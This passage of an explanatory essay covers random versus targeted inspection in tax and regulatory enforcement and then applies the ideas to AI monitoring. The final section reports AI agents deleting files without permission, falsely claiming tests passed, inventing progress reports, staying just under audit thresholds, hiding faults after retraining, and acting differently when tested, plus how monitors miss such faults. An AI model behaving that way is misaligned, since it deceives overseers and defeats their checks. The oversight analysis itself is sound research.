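Mansouri demonstrated this limit in simulations where errors ran from 0 to 1. The range the method could certify for a model's tail risk was on average 0.61 wide with 1,000 records and 0.15 wide with 100,000. Even perfect knowledge of the inspected cases would have left a range about 0.09 wide, because the outcomes of the other cases would still be unknown.

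Mansouri ran a further experiment on loans whose repayment was known. It hid about 55% of the outcomes in 20 different ways, in a pattern that corresponded to a Γ of 3, and then tried to rank three models by tail risk. With no hidden differences assumed, the method ranked the models in all 120 comparisons and got 16 wrong. With Γ set to 3, it ranked 37 of the 60 pairs it compared on the worst 5% of predictions, all correctly, and left the other 23 undecided. An agency that ranks every pair will therefore make some mistakes it could avoid by leaving some pairs undecided.

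Mansouri also worked out which missing results to collect first. The most valuable are those where the chance of a violation is most uncertain and the result would change the model's large errors most, relative to the cost of obtaining it. In the loan data, revealing about 16% of the hidden outcomes in this order removed 61% of the uncertainty about tail risk for a fixed model and threshold, while revealing the same number at random removed 16%. This comparison leaves out other benefits of random selection.

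Mansouri's method assumes that the missing results already exist. That suits tax returns, which don't change after filing, but a restaurant may change between being scored by the model and being inspected. A narrow range doesn't make a model useful either. If a model gave every case a 50% chance of a violation, the method could certify its tail risk exactly, but the model couldn't help anyone decide where to inspect.

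### Senegal sends auditors to both lists

A field trial replaces assumptions about missing results with actual inspections. OSHA's lottery unintentionally served as a trial of the effect of an inspection. An agency can compare two selection methods by letting each choose part of the year's programme and then inspecting all the cases on both lists.

Senegal's tax agency tested a risk-scoring algorithm against its inspectors' choices of which firms to audit. Before 2018, inspectors chose all the firms at their discretion. In the trial, the algorithm chose half of the full audits, in which a team visits the firm. For the shorter desk audits, the inspectors and the algorithm each chose 45%, and the agency picked the remaining 10% at random. The trial plan, *Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and Sarr, 2018), covered 317 full audits and 798 desk audits. Inspectors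 proposed their firms without knowing the algorithm's choices.

The algorithm used a fixed formula rather than machine learning because the agency had few records of past audits to train a model on. It raised a firm's score if its tax return didn't match information from customs or public contracts, or if its figures were unusual for its size and industry. The formula wasn't trained on past audits, so mistakes in how the agency had chosen firms before couldn't carry over into the scores.

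The reported results have changed a good deal over the years:

| Version | Were the algorithm's audits carried out? | What did they find, compared with the inspectors' audits? |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 paper | 4 points less likely to start | Similar payments, but 5 points less likely to find evasion |
| 2024 abstract | Less likely | A similar amount of evasion |
| September 2025 paper | 18 points less likely | 89% less evasion |
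| Revised abstract, early 2026 | 17 points less likely | 47% less evasion |

The first version of the paper was *How to target enforcement at scale* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022). The latest results are in *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025). Its abstract originally gave a figure of 89%, but Bachas and colleagues now give 47%, which is the figure to use.

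The revised abstract doesn't explain the change, which came around the time World Bank staff were checking the paper's code. Reyes Retana and Smith (2026) reported in January that they had reproduced every result in the main text at the third submission, but don't mention the earlier figure. Part of the shift since 2022 may come from more complete data. The published list of the study's files includes audit records labelled May 2022, four months after the first version appeared.

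The choice of measure could also change such a percentage substantially. The 2018 plan listed several measures, including the amount of money, its logarithm and its inverse hyperbolic sine, which behaves like a logarithm but also works when an audit finds nothing. Suppose that 60 of the inspectors' 100 audits find $10,000 each, and 40 of the algorithm's 100 find $15,000 each. Both sets of audits find $600,000 in total. But if analysts average the inverse hyperbolic sine and convert the difference to a percentage in the usual way, the algorithm appears to find 84% less. If they enter the same sums in thousands of dollars, it appears to find 35% less. It is unknown whether anything like this happened in Senegal.

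### Audits that never took place

Audits selected by the algorithm were 17 percentage points less likely to take place, so the trial, like Boston's with restaurants, still had some problem with selective labels, meaning that outcomes are known only for inspected cases. The International Growth Centre (IGC), a research organisation, calls implementation the main bottleneck in Senegal.

An agency can reasonably count missing audits as zero or leave them out. Suppose inspectors carry out 70 of their own 100 choices and 53 of the algorithm's 100, and every completed audit finds $10,000. If the agency counts the missing audits as zero, the algorithm's list brings in 24% less than the inspectors' list. If it counts only completed audits, the lists do equally well. The first comparison measures what the agency gains by adopting the algorithm with its present staff. The second comes closer to measuring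 how well the algorithm chooses, but it can mislead because inspectors decided which of the algorithm's choices to pursue.

Inspectors may have had good reasons to skip some of the algorithm's cases. An inspector might know that a firm has closed or that its strange figures have an innocent explanation. She might also prefer her own choices, or put less effort into cases that someone else gave her. In the trial, inspectors could recognise the firms they had proposed, and the agency didn't change their pay or career incentives. According to Brockmeyer's 2024 abstract, differences between firms that appear in the data can't explain why inspectors carried out fewer of the algorithm's audits. Private knowledge and reluctance both remain possible explanations.

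In the 2022 paper, giving inspectors information about a firm's risks made them more likely to start its audit but didn't significantly increase what they found, so some of the gap in completed audits may have been reluctance that an explanation could overcome. The algorithm was more likely than inspectors to pick firms with detectable evasion when customs or other outside data were available, which was the case for only about 28% of taxpayers, and less likely when they weren't. Inspectors seem to have had private knowledge about the remaining firms that wasn't in the records.

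If inspectors chose cases using knowledge that isn't in the data, reweighting past audits in Senegal would give the wrong answer, because it assumes they had no such knowledge. The same problem affects the finding by Bachas and colleagues that even a machine-learning algorithm would have raised detected evasion only moderately, because any such estimate has to rely on the audits that inspectors carried out.

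Algorithms did better at another task in Senegal, valuing property in the capital. *Discretion versus algorithms* (Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr, 2026) found that the algorithms' valuations were more accurate and fairer than those of officials using their own discretion. The researchers could check both against valuations by real estate assessors, so they didn't have to rely on the officials' choices to judge accuracy.

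## How much random inspection is needed, and what does it cost?

An agency that picks some of its cases at random, as Senegal's did with a tenth of its desk audits, can avoid many of these assumptions, but its inspectors spend part of their time on businesses that are probably following the rules. How much time this takes depends partly on how the agency explores, since a simple lottery is only one method.

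### Three ways to explore

The simplest remedy is epsilon-greedy selection. For each inspection, the agency picks a case at random with a small probability, ε, and otherwise picks the highest-scoring case left on the list. With ε at 10% and 100 inspections a year, about ten inspections are random.

Even this much random inspection can redirect the agency that kept inspecting group A (true rate 20%) because it found only one violation in its first ten visits to B (true rate 30%). If the groups are the same size, about five random visits a year go to B. After three years the agency will have found, on average, 5.5 violations in 25 visits there, including the first ten. Its estimate for B is then 22%, so the greedy visits switch to B. From then on the agency finds about 29.5 violations a year instead of 20. If it stopped the random visits and sent every inspector to B, it would find half a violation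 more a year.

Another approach adds a bonus for uncertainty, called an upper confidence bound. Henderson and colleagues built one for tax audits from the separate predictions of a random forest's trees:

score = average prediction + Z × variance of the trees' predictions

Z sets how much the agency values learning. If two returns have the same average prediction, the one whose predictions vary more across the trees gets the higher score.

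The bonus is meant to shrink as results come in, but the trees' predictions can also differ because some cases are hard to predict however much data the agency has. In the tax data, for example, the model's errors varied most for people with high incomes, so the method audited more of them without finding more money. The method also has no random selection. Once the scores are set, each return is certain to be either audited or skipped, so the agency can't weight the results to represent the returns it skipped.

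Thompson sampling, a related method, does use chance. It draws a score for each case from the model's range of plausible scores, then inspects the cases with the highest draws. But when Henderson and colleagues simulated each round 1,000 times on census survey data, about 75% of the estimated inspection probabilities were zero.

The third remedy is to select cases at random, but give riskier cases a higher chance of selection. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, propose this for insurers deciding which claims to investigate. A claim with a predicted 20% chance of fraud would be twice as likely to be investigated as one with a predicted 10% chance. In their simulations, always investigating the claims most likely to be fraudulent could stop a model from learning the right answer. With the weighted random selection, the model appeared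 to learn it, though they have not proved that it always will.

There is a proof that an insurer can fit its model to the selected claims as if it had chosen them at random, provided the selection used only recorded information and the model has the right form. This doesn't help the insurer estimate how common fraud is, because the selected claims still contain more fraud than claims in general.

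### How Adaptive Bin Sampling works

Henderson and colleagues designed a version of this lottery, Adaptive Bin Sampling, that finds violations and measures prevalence in the same round. It has seven steps:

1. The model predicts what an inspection of each case would find.
2. The agency takes a fixed number of the highest-scoring cases outright.
3. It converts the other scores using a curve that keeps them in the same order. A steep curve favours the riskiest cases strongly, while a nearly flat one treats all cases almost alike.
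4. It sorts these cases into bins with similar converted scores. Each bin must contain at least as many cases as there are inspections left.
5. It gives each bin a share of the draws in proportion to the bin's average converted score. It can also set a minimum share, so that no bin is nearly ignored.
6. For each remaining inspection, it draws a bin using those shares, then draws a case from that bin with equal odds.
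7. When the results arrive, it weights them to estimate prevalence and retrains the model on all the results so far.

Suppose an agency oversees 1,000 firms and can inspect 100 of them. It inspects the 60 top-ranked firms, which leaves 40 inspections for the other 940.

| Bin | Firms | Average converted score | Share of draws | Expected inspections | Inclusion probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
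| Taken outright | 60 | – | – | 60 | 100% |
| High | 100 | 0.6 | 60% | 24 | 24% |
| Middle | 200 | 0.3 | 30% | 12 | 6% |
| Low | 640 | 0.1 | 10% | 4 | 0.625% |

The inclusion probability is the number of draws times the bin's share, divided by the number of firms in the bin. For the low bin, that is 40 × 0.1 / 640. The bins make this calculation easy. If the agency instead updated every firm's odds after each draw, it would soon struggle to work out what the odds had been.

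The draw needs a real source of random numbers. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents had to send about 1% of customer requests, chosen at random, for human review. In 384 decisions about requests that carried no identifying number, four models picked none. In 2,304 decisions without an outside source of randomness, they picked 78, and every pick followed a simple rule, such as choosing request numbers divisible by 100. Anyone who discovered such a rule could avoid review, and the inclusion probabilities would be wrong.

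### Dividing each finding by its odds

The Horvitz–Thompson method turns the findings into an estimate for all cases by dividing each one by its inclusion probability:

estimated prevalence = (1 / N) × the sum of yᵢ / pᵢ over all inspected cases

Here N is the number of cases, inspected or not; yᵢ is 1 if inspectors found a violation at case i and 0 if they didn't; and pᵢ is the case's inclusion probability.

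The estimate is right on average because the two uses of pᵢ cancel out. Case i has a chance pᵢ of entering the sum and contributes yᵢ / pᵢ if it does, so its average contribution is yᵢ. A bad model makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it, as long as every case has some chance of inspection.

Suppose a regulator rates 900 firms as low-risk and 100 as high-risk. It inspects low-risk firms with a probability of 1%, and finds one violation in nine visits. It inspects high-risk firms with a probability of 50%, and finds 20 violations in 50 visits. The estimated number of violators is:

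1 / 0.01 + 20 / 0.5 = 100 + 40 = 140

That is 14% of the 1,000 firms, far below the raw hit rate of 36%.

However, most of this estimate comes from one visit. The estimate would have been 4% if the nine low-risk visits had found no violations, and 24% if they had found two. If 100 low-risk firms are in violation, nine random visits will miss all of them about a third of the time.

Most of the noise in the estimate comes from low-risk violators. If the regulator draws each firm independently, every violator adds (1 − p) / p to the variance of the estimated total, where p is the firm's chance of being drawn. That is 99 for a low-risk violator and 1 for a high-risk one. With 100 low-risk and 40 high-risk violators, the standard error (the square root of the variance) is about 100 firms, or ten percentage points.

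The regulator could reduce the standard error to about 5.6 points by moving 20 of the 50 high-risk visits to low-risk firms. But it would find about six fewer violations, because inspectors find a violation on 40% of high-risk visits and only 11% of low-risk visits.

### A test on nine years of tax audits

Henderson and colleagues compared these methods using the IRS's random research audits for tax years 2006 to 2014. The IRS had audited every return in the data, so the researchers knew what each method would have found.

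In each simulated year, a method could choose 600 returns from a pool of more than 10,000. It used a random forest with 500 pieces of information from each return. Audit results arrived a year late, so the choices for 2008 could draw only on audits from 2006. Every method chose entirely at random in the first two years. The researchers repeated the test 20 times, each time with a different random 80% of the returns.

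They also used each method to estimate the average error on all returns. They averaged the model's predictions for greedy selection, the upper confidence bound and ordinary epsilon-greedy, and used the Horvitz–Thompson method for Adaptive Bin Sampling.

| Method | Tax found | Average error in the estimate | Spread of the estimate between runs | No-change rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
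| Upper confidence bound | $42.4 million | 15.3% | 9.4% | 38.6% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, set for revenue | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Epsilon-greedy, 10% random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| The same audits, estimating from the random 10% only | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, set for a steadier estimate | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
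| All random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

All the methods except all-random selection have overlapping margins of error for the amount of tax they found, so their ranking is uncertain. But in the test, the best adaptive setting found over three times as much tax as random selection while giving an estimate with almost no bias.

The average error was only 0.4% because overestimates in some runs nearly cancelled out underestimates in others. A typical single estimate was off by 34%, measured by the root mean square error, compared with 21.5% for greedy selection, 13.1% for all-random selection and 10.5% for epsilon-greedy. An agency that wanted the closest figure for a single year would have done best with epsilon-greedy and a model.

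Henderson and colleagues nevertheless consider estimates with no guarantee against bias unacceptable for many public purposes. One good reason is that averaging over several years shrinks random errors but not a bias that runs in the same direction every year. If the errors are independent, a spread of 31% falls to about 10% over nine years. Another reason is that an agency can't tell how large the bias is from its greedy audits alone. The researchers could measure it in their simulation because they knew the true answer.

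The model-based estimates were also steadier because the model reused results from earlier years, while Adaptive Bin Sampling's estimate used only the latest year's results. The researchers suggest combining the two approaches in future work.

### Why greedy selection looked so good

Greedy selection probably found the most tax partly because model errors and changing returns led to unplanned exploration. Even in later years, many of the returns it picked were similar to those a random draw would have picked. It also started with the results of 1,200 random audits from the first two years, which a real agency might not have.

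The model's estimate of the national average was biased because finding tax and measuring it need different data. After the first two years, nearly all of its new results came from returns with high predicted errors. To estimate the average, it also had to predict errors on millions of ordinary returns, for which it had few recent results. Making 60 of the 600 audits random cut the bias from 16.4% to 6.1%.

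The pool's size may also have made greedy selection look better than it would in practice. Choosing 600 returns from about 11,300 means auditing one in 19, so the method had to go some way down its ranked list, which added some variety by accident. The IRS audited only about one in 190 returns for 2014. An agency that audits so small a share can fill its whole programme with similar cases and get much less of that variety. Henderson and colleagues warn that greedy selection may not explore enough in a larger population.

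The test could also understate the cost of random audits. The IRS's research sample has a larger share of complicated and high-income returns than the population does. In 2014, audits in the sample found an average of $5,024, but weighting the results to represent all taxpayers lowers the average to $1,218. Choosing among all taxpayers with equal probability would therefore find much less per audit than the test's random audits did.

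Greedy selection was no longer the best method when the researchers ran a similar test on census survey data, which is steadier. The task was to find people with high incomes from other facts about them, and the upper confidence bound did best. Epsilon-greedy earned 29% more with a 40% random share than with a 20% share, so the benefit of the extra exploration outweighed the loss from making fewer greedy picks.

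The tax test also estimated the cost of keeping the IRS's research audits separate from its operational ones. Models trained only on the random audits found $1.3 million to $6.2 million less than models that also learned from the audits they had chosen. The researchers see this as a reason to explore adding operational results to the IRS's training data, while carefully correcting for how the agency chose those audits.

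### How many random inspections are enough?

The number of random inspections needed depends on what the agency wants to know. The figures below assume a simple random draw from a large population and 95% confidence. The first three also assume a violation rate near 50%, which requires the largest sample.

| Aim | Random inspections needed |
|---|---|
| Estimate the violation rate to within ten percentage points | 96 |
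| Estimate it to within five points | 384 |
| Estimate it to within three points | 1,067 |
| See at least one example of something present in one case in 100 | 299 |
| See at least one example of something present in one case in 1,000 | 2,995 |

The size of the population hardly affects these numbers unless the population is small. A national tax agency that does a million audits could estimate the overall violation rate among taxpayers to within three percentage points by making about 0.1% of those audits random. The same precision for each of ten groups of taxpayers would require about ten times as many random audits, which is why the IRS's shrinking research sample hurts its estimates for particular groups most.

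Small regulators have a much harder time estimating their violation rates. The invented city with 1,000 restaurants and 100 visits a year would have to make 88 of them random to know its violation rate to within ten points. With 20 random visits, the margin is about 22 points. The city could combine five years of results to narrow the margin to about ten points, but only if its kitchens hadn't changed much over those years.

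In 2018 guidance, the US government asked federal agencies to estimate their rate of improper payments to within three percentage points. Henderson and colleagues calculate that this would take about 975 random audits in a pool the size of theirs, more than the 600 they allowed each method. Later guidance gave agencies more freedom.

Breaking a feedback loop can take far fewer random inspections than measuring prevalence precisely. The agency stuck on A needed only about 15 in B, because it only had to learn which group had the higher rate. If the true rates had been 20% and 21%, it would have needed many more, but the mistake would also have mattered little.

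### What the agency gives up

In the tax test, the cost rose faster than the random share:

| Share of audits chosen at random | Tax found | Spread of the estimate from random audits |
|---|---|---|
| None | $43.6 million | – |
| 10% | $41.3 million | 37.4% |
| 20% | $38.7 million | 29.9% |
| 40% | $33.1 million | 20.6% |
| 100% | $12.7 million | 14.7% |

The first ten percentage points of random audits cost $2.3 million and the next ten $2.6 million. From 40% to 100%, each ten points cost an average of $3.4 million. The cost probably rises because the first random audits replace the least promising ones on the model's list, while later ones replace increasingly better picks. Adaptive Bin Sampling's steadier setting beat a 20% random share on both measures, with $40.5 million and a spread of 24.5%, because its draws favoured returns likely to have larger errors.

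An agency whose ranking is less reliable can't count on its first few random audits costing less than later ones. In *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2023) used a 40% fall in IRS audits between tax years 2010 and 2014 to find that additional audits raised about as much revenue as the average one. If that still holds, every audit the IRS moves from its normal programme to a random draw costs it the revenue of an average audit.

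The strongest field evidence against random inspection comes from India. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with an environmental regulator to double the inspection rate at a group of industrial plants, assigning the extra inspections by lottery. The plants improved their compliance only slightly, and the random inspections found fewer extreme polluters than the inspections the regulator chose itself.

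The regulator concentrated its inspections on the plants it expected to be dirtiest, which could receive ten a year, while half of all plants received less than one. Using a model based on the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimate that the inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have.

This is a good reason not to replace inspectors' judgement with a lottery, but a weaker reason not to make a small share of visits random. If each random visit achieves a third as much as a chosen one, making 10% of visits random reduces the total effect by about 7%. The loss would be smaller if the random visits replaced the regulator's least useful ones. Duflo and colleagues also found that the regulator had poor information about pollution, and that better monitoring would cut emissions. A regulator with poor information has more to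 learn from plants it seldom visits. The researchers could measure the regulator's skill at choosing plants only because a lottery had sent inspectors to some it would not have chosen.

Random inspection also burdens more people who have done nothing wrong. In the tax test, 53.1% of random audits ended with no change, meaning an error of less than $200 or none, compared with 36.5% under greedy selection. That is about 100 more people in 600 audits. A 10% random share raised the no-change rate by only 1.8 percentage points, or about 11 people in 600. Research audits can be especially burdensome because auditors check nearly every line of the return. Henderson and colleagues point to evidence that fruitless audits can make people less compliant afterwards.

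### Do random inspections deter violations?

An audit can raise money after it has closed if the taxpayer reports more honestly in later years. Boning and colleagues used the IRS's random audits to measure this effect and found that the later revenue was at least three times the revenue from the audit itself. On average, $1 spent on auditing brings in $2.17 at first. With later payments included, audits of people in the top tenth by income bring in more than $12 for each extra dollar spent, and audits of people in the bottom half bring in $5.

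An agency that ranks audits only by their immediate yield therefore undervalues all of them. But random audits aren't necessarily a better investment than targeted ones, because people caught by targeted audits may also pay more later. The deterrent effect was fairly consistent across income groups, so counting it wouldn't greatly change which groups are worth auditing. The finding is better evidence for keeping some random audits for measurement than for greatly increasing their number.

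Random selection could also deter people whom the agency never audits. If a model always passes over returns below some score, people who work out the cutoff can cheat safely, whereas random selection leaves everyone with some risk. Adaptive Bin Sampling's minimum share for each bin has this effect, as Henderson and colleagues note, although they didn't simulate how taxpayers would react. They describe the evidence on the deterrent effect of audits as mixed. The risk of a random audit can deter only people who know about it, and there is little research on whether taxpayers know their chances of an audit. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) reports a training experiment in which slightly more of a language model's outputs than expected fell just below the threshold for targeted audits, while random audits left no threshold to stay under.

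Caspi, Goldin and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Tax Audits Using Predictions*, work out when a lottery is the best policy even for an agency that isn't trying to learn anything. Leaving out some refinements, the net benefit of one more audit in a group of similar returns is:

R(1 − g) + D − C − gH

R is the tax and penalties the audit recovers, D is the extra revenue from people who report more honestly because the audit rate rose, C is the agency's cost, and H is the taxpayer's cost. The weight g is the value of a dollar to the audited taxpayer relative to a dollar of public money.

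Suppose an audit recovers $400 and costs the agency $300 and the taxpayer $200. If g is 1, the recovered tax has no net value, because it only moves money from the taxpayer to the government. The audit is then worthwhile only if it deters more than $500 of evasion. If g is 0.5, perhaps because the taxpayers in this group are rich, deterring $200 of evasion is enough.

Each additional audit may deter less as the audit rate rises, because fewer people are left to deter, so the best rate for a group can lie between zero and 100%. The agency picks that share of the group's returns at random because it can't tell them apart or chooses not to. The analysis therefore supports random selection within groups, at a different rate for each group, rather than the same rate for everyone.

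The formula also leaves out the main reason for exploration in a feedback loop, which is to find out whether the agency is wrong about a whole group. Caspi and colleagues assume that the agency already knows how noncompliance is distributed in the population and only has to interpret each return. In one extension, the agency learns from an audit about that taxpayer's future liability, but it still doesn't learn whether it was wrong about the group. An agency that used the formula as it stands would therefore do too little random inspection.

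### Who is protected, and who is exposed

Random inspections can also protect people who report violations. If an inspector arrives a week after a worker complains, the employer may guess that someone reported the problem, and perhaps who. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (2026) proves that a purely random schedule reveals nothing about reports, because reports don't change the probability of any sequence of inspections. That protection is complete only because the agency ignores the reports, which few agencies could justify. But if employers know that an agency chooses some inspections at random, they can be less sure that a complaint led to a visit.

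A lottery also changes how the burden of inspection falls on people who follow the rules. Under greedy selection, an honest café owner whose business resembles those of past violators may face an inspection every year, while another honest owner never does. In a simple lottery, both face the same odds. Inspection can still be harder on some people than on others. For example, an eligible claimant who struggles to answer the IRS's letters can lose her credit in a random audit too.

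Giving everyone an equal chance of random inspection can also shift inspections away from the people with the largest violations. In the tax test, the methods that found more tax tended to audit people with higher incomes, so a larger random share would mean more audits of people with ordinary incomes. An agency can limit this by giving high-income groups a higher chance of selection, as the IRS's research programme does, and weighting the results to correct for the difference.

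## Do the same loops arise when AI systems oversee other AI systems?

Companies that develop AI also face an inspection problem. Their systems increasingly work as agents, which carry out long tasks such as writing and running code. Each task leaves a log of what the agent was told, what it did and often how it reasoned. Nobody can read millions of logs, so developers use a second AI system, called a monitor, to score them, and people review the ones it flags. The monitor is a selection model, and the reviewer's verdict on a log is the label. If developers use those verdicts to tune the next monitor, its blind spots can last for the same reason a tax agency's can.

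### What developers have described

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers that monitor the company's own agents for misaligned or unauthorised behaviour. Layer 0 consists of activation probes, small detectors that read a model's internal signals. The next three layers are a model-based reviewer, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation, after which people respond. The monitoring covers every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest.

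The order of the layers suggests that checks that use few resources narrow the field for those that use more. If, hypothetically, the first check forwards 100,000 of 10 million logs and later layers cut these to 200, people read only those 200. No one reads the 9.9 million logs that the first check held back, so no one can discover where it was wrong about them.

Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?*, describe a general version of this arrangement, intended to save computing power. A cheap predictor scores every possible task, an expensive system carries out only the promising ones, and the outcomes retrain the predictor. The rule for choosing a task is:

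chance of selection = exp(β × û) / Z if û ≥ κ, and 0 if û < κ

Here û is the task's predicted usefulness, κ is the threshold, β sets how strongly the rule favours high predictions, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The selection is partly random, but only among tasks scored above the threshold. A task that the predictor wrongly scores below κ is never carried out, so its outcome can't correct the score. Wang and colleagues therefore limit the method to problems with a reliable predictor and warn that it doesn't replace exploration where the predictor is uncertain.

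There is good evidence that monitoring data reaches later monitors. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has a policy of regularly updating its classifiers with data from its other safeguards, according to wording reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company policies. The sources include monitoring after the fact, incident response, payments to outsiders who report flaws, and red-teaming (deliberate attacks on a system to find its weaknesses).

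*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one such source. After each of its responses, Claude receives a short instruction to assess the conversation. It states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm is involved and whether Claude refused, and adds a priority score for human review and a one-sentence explanation. These assessments have helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers since June 2026.

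However, the claim that any monitor learns mostly from human verdicts on flagged logs is an inference. Red-teamers and outside researchers find problems without relying on a monitor's flags, and their findings weaken the loop, as workers' complaints do for a safety agency.

Random review is less well documented. OpenAI audits its current internal traffic and also tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. Such an audit can show how much the monitors miss only if it includes logs they didn't flag, and it can give an unbiased estimate only if each log had a known chance of selection.

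### Where a monitor would stop learning

Suppose a company's agents sometimes delete files without permission and sometimes report that a test passed when they never ran it. If the monitor gives the false reports low scores, reviewers see almost none of them, so the next monitor has as little data on them as the invented city's model had on delivery kitchens.

A company would repeat predictive policing's mistake with patrols if it assigned reviewers to products by the number of faults found in each, without adjusting for how many of each product's logs they had read.

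Signals from users can direct the search elsewhere, but they are selective too. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI's AI judges look for conversations in which the user's mood worsens, then consider whether ChatGPT did anything wrong. ChatGPT is about twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules for its models in these conversations as in others. The judges found, for example, that ChatGPT had promised to work in the background, which it couldn't do, and had invented progress reports while the user waited for hours.

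A search can double the hit rate and still miss most violations. Suppose the user's mood worsens in 5% of 10 million conversations, and that 2% of these contain a violation, compared with 1% of the rest. Searching only the conversations where the mood worsens would cover 10,000 violations and miss 95,000. It would be especially poor at finding wrong answers that please users, since those users have no reason to become upset.

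Sheahan calls the method part of a "self-strengthening oversight loop". The judges find problems that OpenAI had not told them to expect, so the method is useful for exploration. But if OpenAI trained its next monitor only on these findings, the monitor would learn most about faults that annoy users.

A one-sentence explanation of why a conversation looks dangerous saves the reviewer time, but it may sway her verdict, as a risk score may sway an inspector's. A developer such as Anthropic could measure the effect by giving reviewers a mix of flagged and unflagged logs without the scores or explanations.

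### When the developer retrains the system being watched

An AI developer can retrain the overseen system as well as the monitor, so the feedback loop can run through changes to either one. This differs from tax enforcement, where the agency can't retrain taxpayers.

Suppose 10 million logs contain 1,000 unauthorised deletions and 1,000 false reports. The monitor catches 90% of the deletions and 10% of the false reports. The company then retrains its agents on what the monitor caught, which removes 90% of the deletions but none of the false reports.

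| | Before retraining the agents | After |
|---|---|---|
| Deletions | 1,000 | 100 |
| False reports | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Faults the monitor catches | 1,000 | 190 |
| Faults the monitor misses | 1,000 | 910 |
| Share of faults caught | 50% | 17% |

The retraining reduced the total number of faults by 45%. But the number the monitor caught fell by 81%, so a company that judged its agents by the monitor's findings would greatly overestimate their improvement. The monitor also caught a smaller share of the faults than before, even though it hadn't changed, because most of the faults it was good at finding were gone.

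Retraining might teach agents to hide a fault rather than correct it. OpenAI treats this as a design problem for its system and discusses how to monitor agents without rewarding them for disguising what they do. People who misuse AI also adapt. Anthropic warns in its report on the safeguards for its more capable models that the safeguards' effectiveness may change as attackers and defenders respond to each other.

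### Old logs can be read again

A developer can go back to logs it skipped and review them with a better monitor, because the logs don't change. The same was true of the Italian tax returns that auditors examined years late. A dirty kitchen, however, may be clean by the time anyone realises that an inspector should have gone there.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that, from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to stop Claude from helping anyone make a biological weapon did not run on the platforms where contractors rate its answers. The setting that turned off blocking also stopped the system from recording flags. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated roughly 133 million exchanges.

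The transcripts still existed, so Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, check everything the contractors and its own teams had written. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations might have had both harmless and harmful uses.

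A regulator could rarely recover eleven months of missed inspections. Sonnet 5 had flagged all 92 transcripts that staff read, so their review could reveal false alarms but not cases it had missed. The random sample of 30 supports only a rough conclusion, even about red-teaming, because if as many as 34 of the 378 transcripts had contained clear misuse, a sample of that size with none would still not be very surprising.

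The gap also lay outside the area that Anthropic was checking. Its previous risk report hadn't considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk. A random sample of any size from the company's monitored traffic would have missed them, because exchanges on those platforms had no chance of being selected. The company concluded that there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". A random sample can represent all of the models' behaviour only if the developer has a complete list of where they run.

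A second review can also find only what the log contains. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes OpenAI's own assessment that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than earlier models, so its logs may contain less of the evidence a reviewer needs.

### Planting faults whose answer is known

A developer can test a monitor quite safely by adding logs with known faults to its queue and counting how many it flags. A health department would hardly test an inspector this way, because it would have to create a real hazard in a kitchen.

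Suppose reviewers find 800 real faults by checking logs that a monitor flagged. The company also planted 50 faulty logs, and the monitor flagged 40 of them. If the planted faults resemble the real ones, the monitor catches about 80%, and there are about 1,000 real faults in total. With only 50 planted logs, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate is 66% to 90%, which puts the total between about 890 and 1,210.

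The assumption that planted faults resemble real ones is hard to defend for faults nobody has thought of. Replaying real incidents is more realistic, but it only covers incidents that somebody noticed. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* describes an earlier OpenAI monitor that reviewed tens of millions of agent runs and caught every incident staff had reported, and others they hadn't. If staff had reported a random sample of 20 incidents, catching all of them would suggest that the monitor caught at least 86% of all incidents. But staff mostly notice visible failures, which are probably also the easiest for a monitor to catch.

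A developer can test the monitor by planting a finished log, but testing the overseen system means staging a situation in which it could misbehave and observing what it does. A capable model may recognise the situation as a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats a model's awareness of being evaluated as a reason test results may not hold outside the test, and combines fixed tests with monitoring of real use, simulated deployment and adversarial audits.

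An AI system may behave better when it recognises a test, just as a restaurant owner may clean up for an announced inspection. Reviewing ordinary logs at random after the work is done gives the system no staged situation to recognise. It may still behave better if it expects monitoring in general, which would be a benefit as long as the monitoring continued.

### Blind spots in common

Unlike an inspector and a café owner, who rarely learned about hygiene from the same source, two AI models may have learned from much of the same text. Developers also often use one of their own models to check another. If both models make the same mistakes, the monitor will tend to approve the other model's errors.

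*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Goel and colleagues, measures how far models' errors overlap. A simplified version of the measure is:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Here, two models agree on a question if both get it right or both get it wrong. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models give each answer, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

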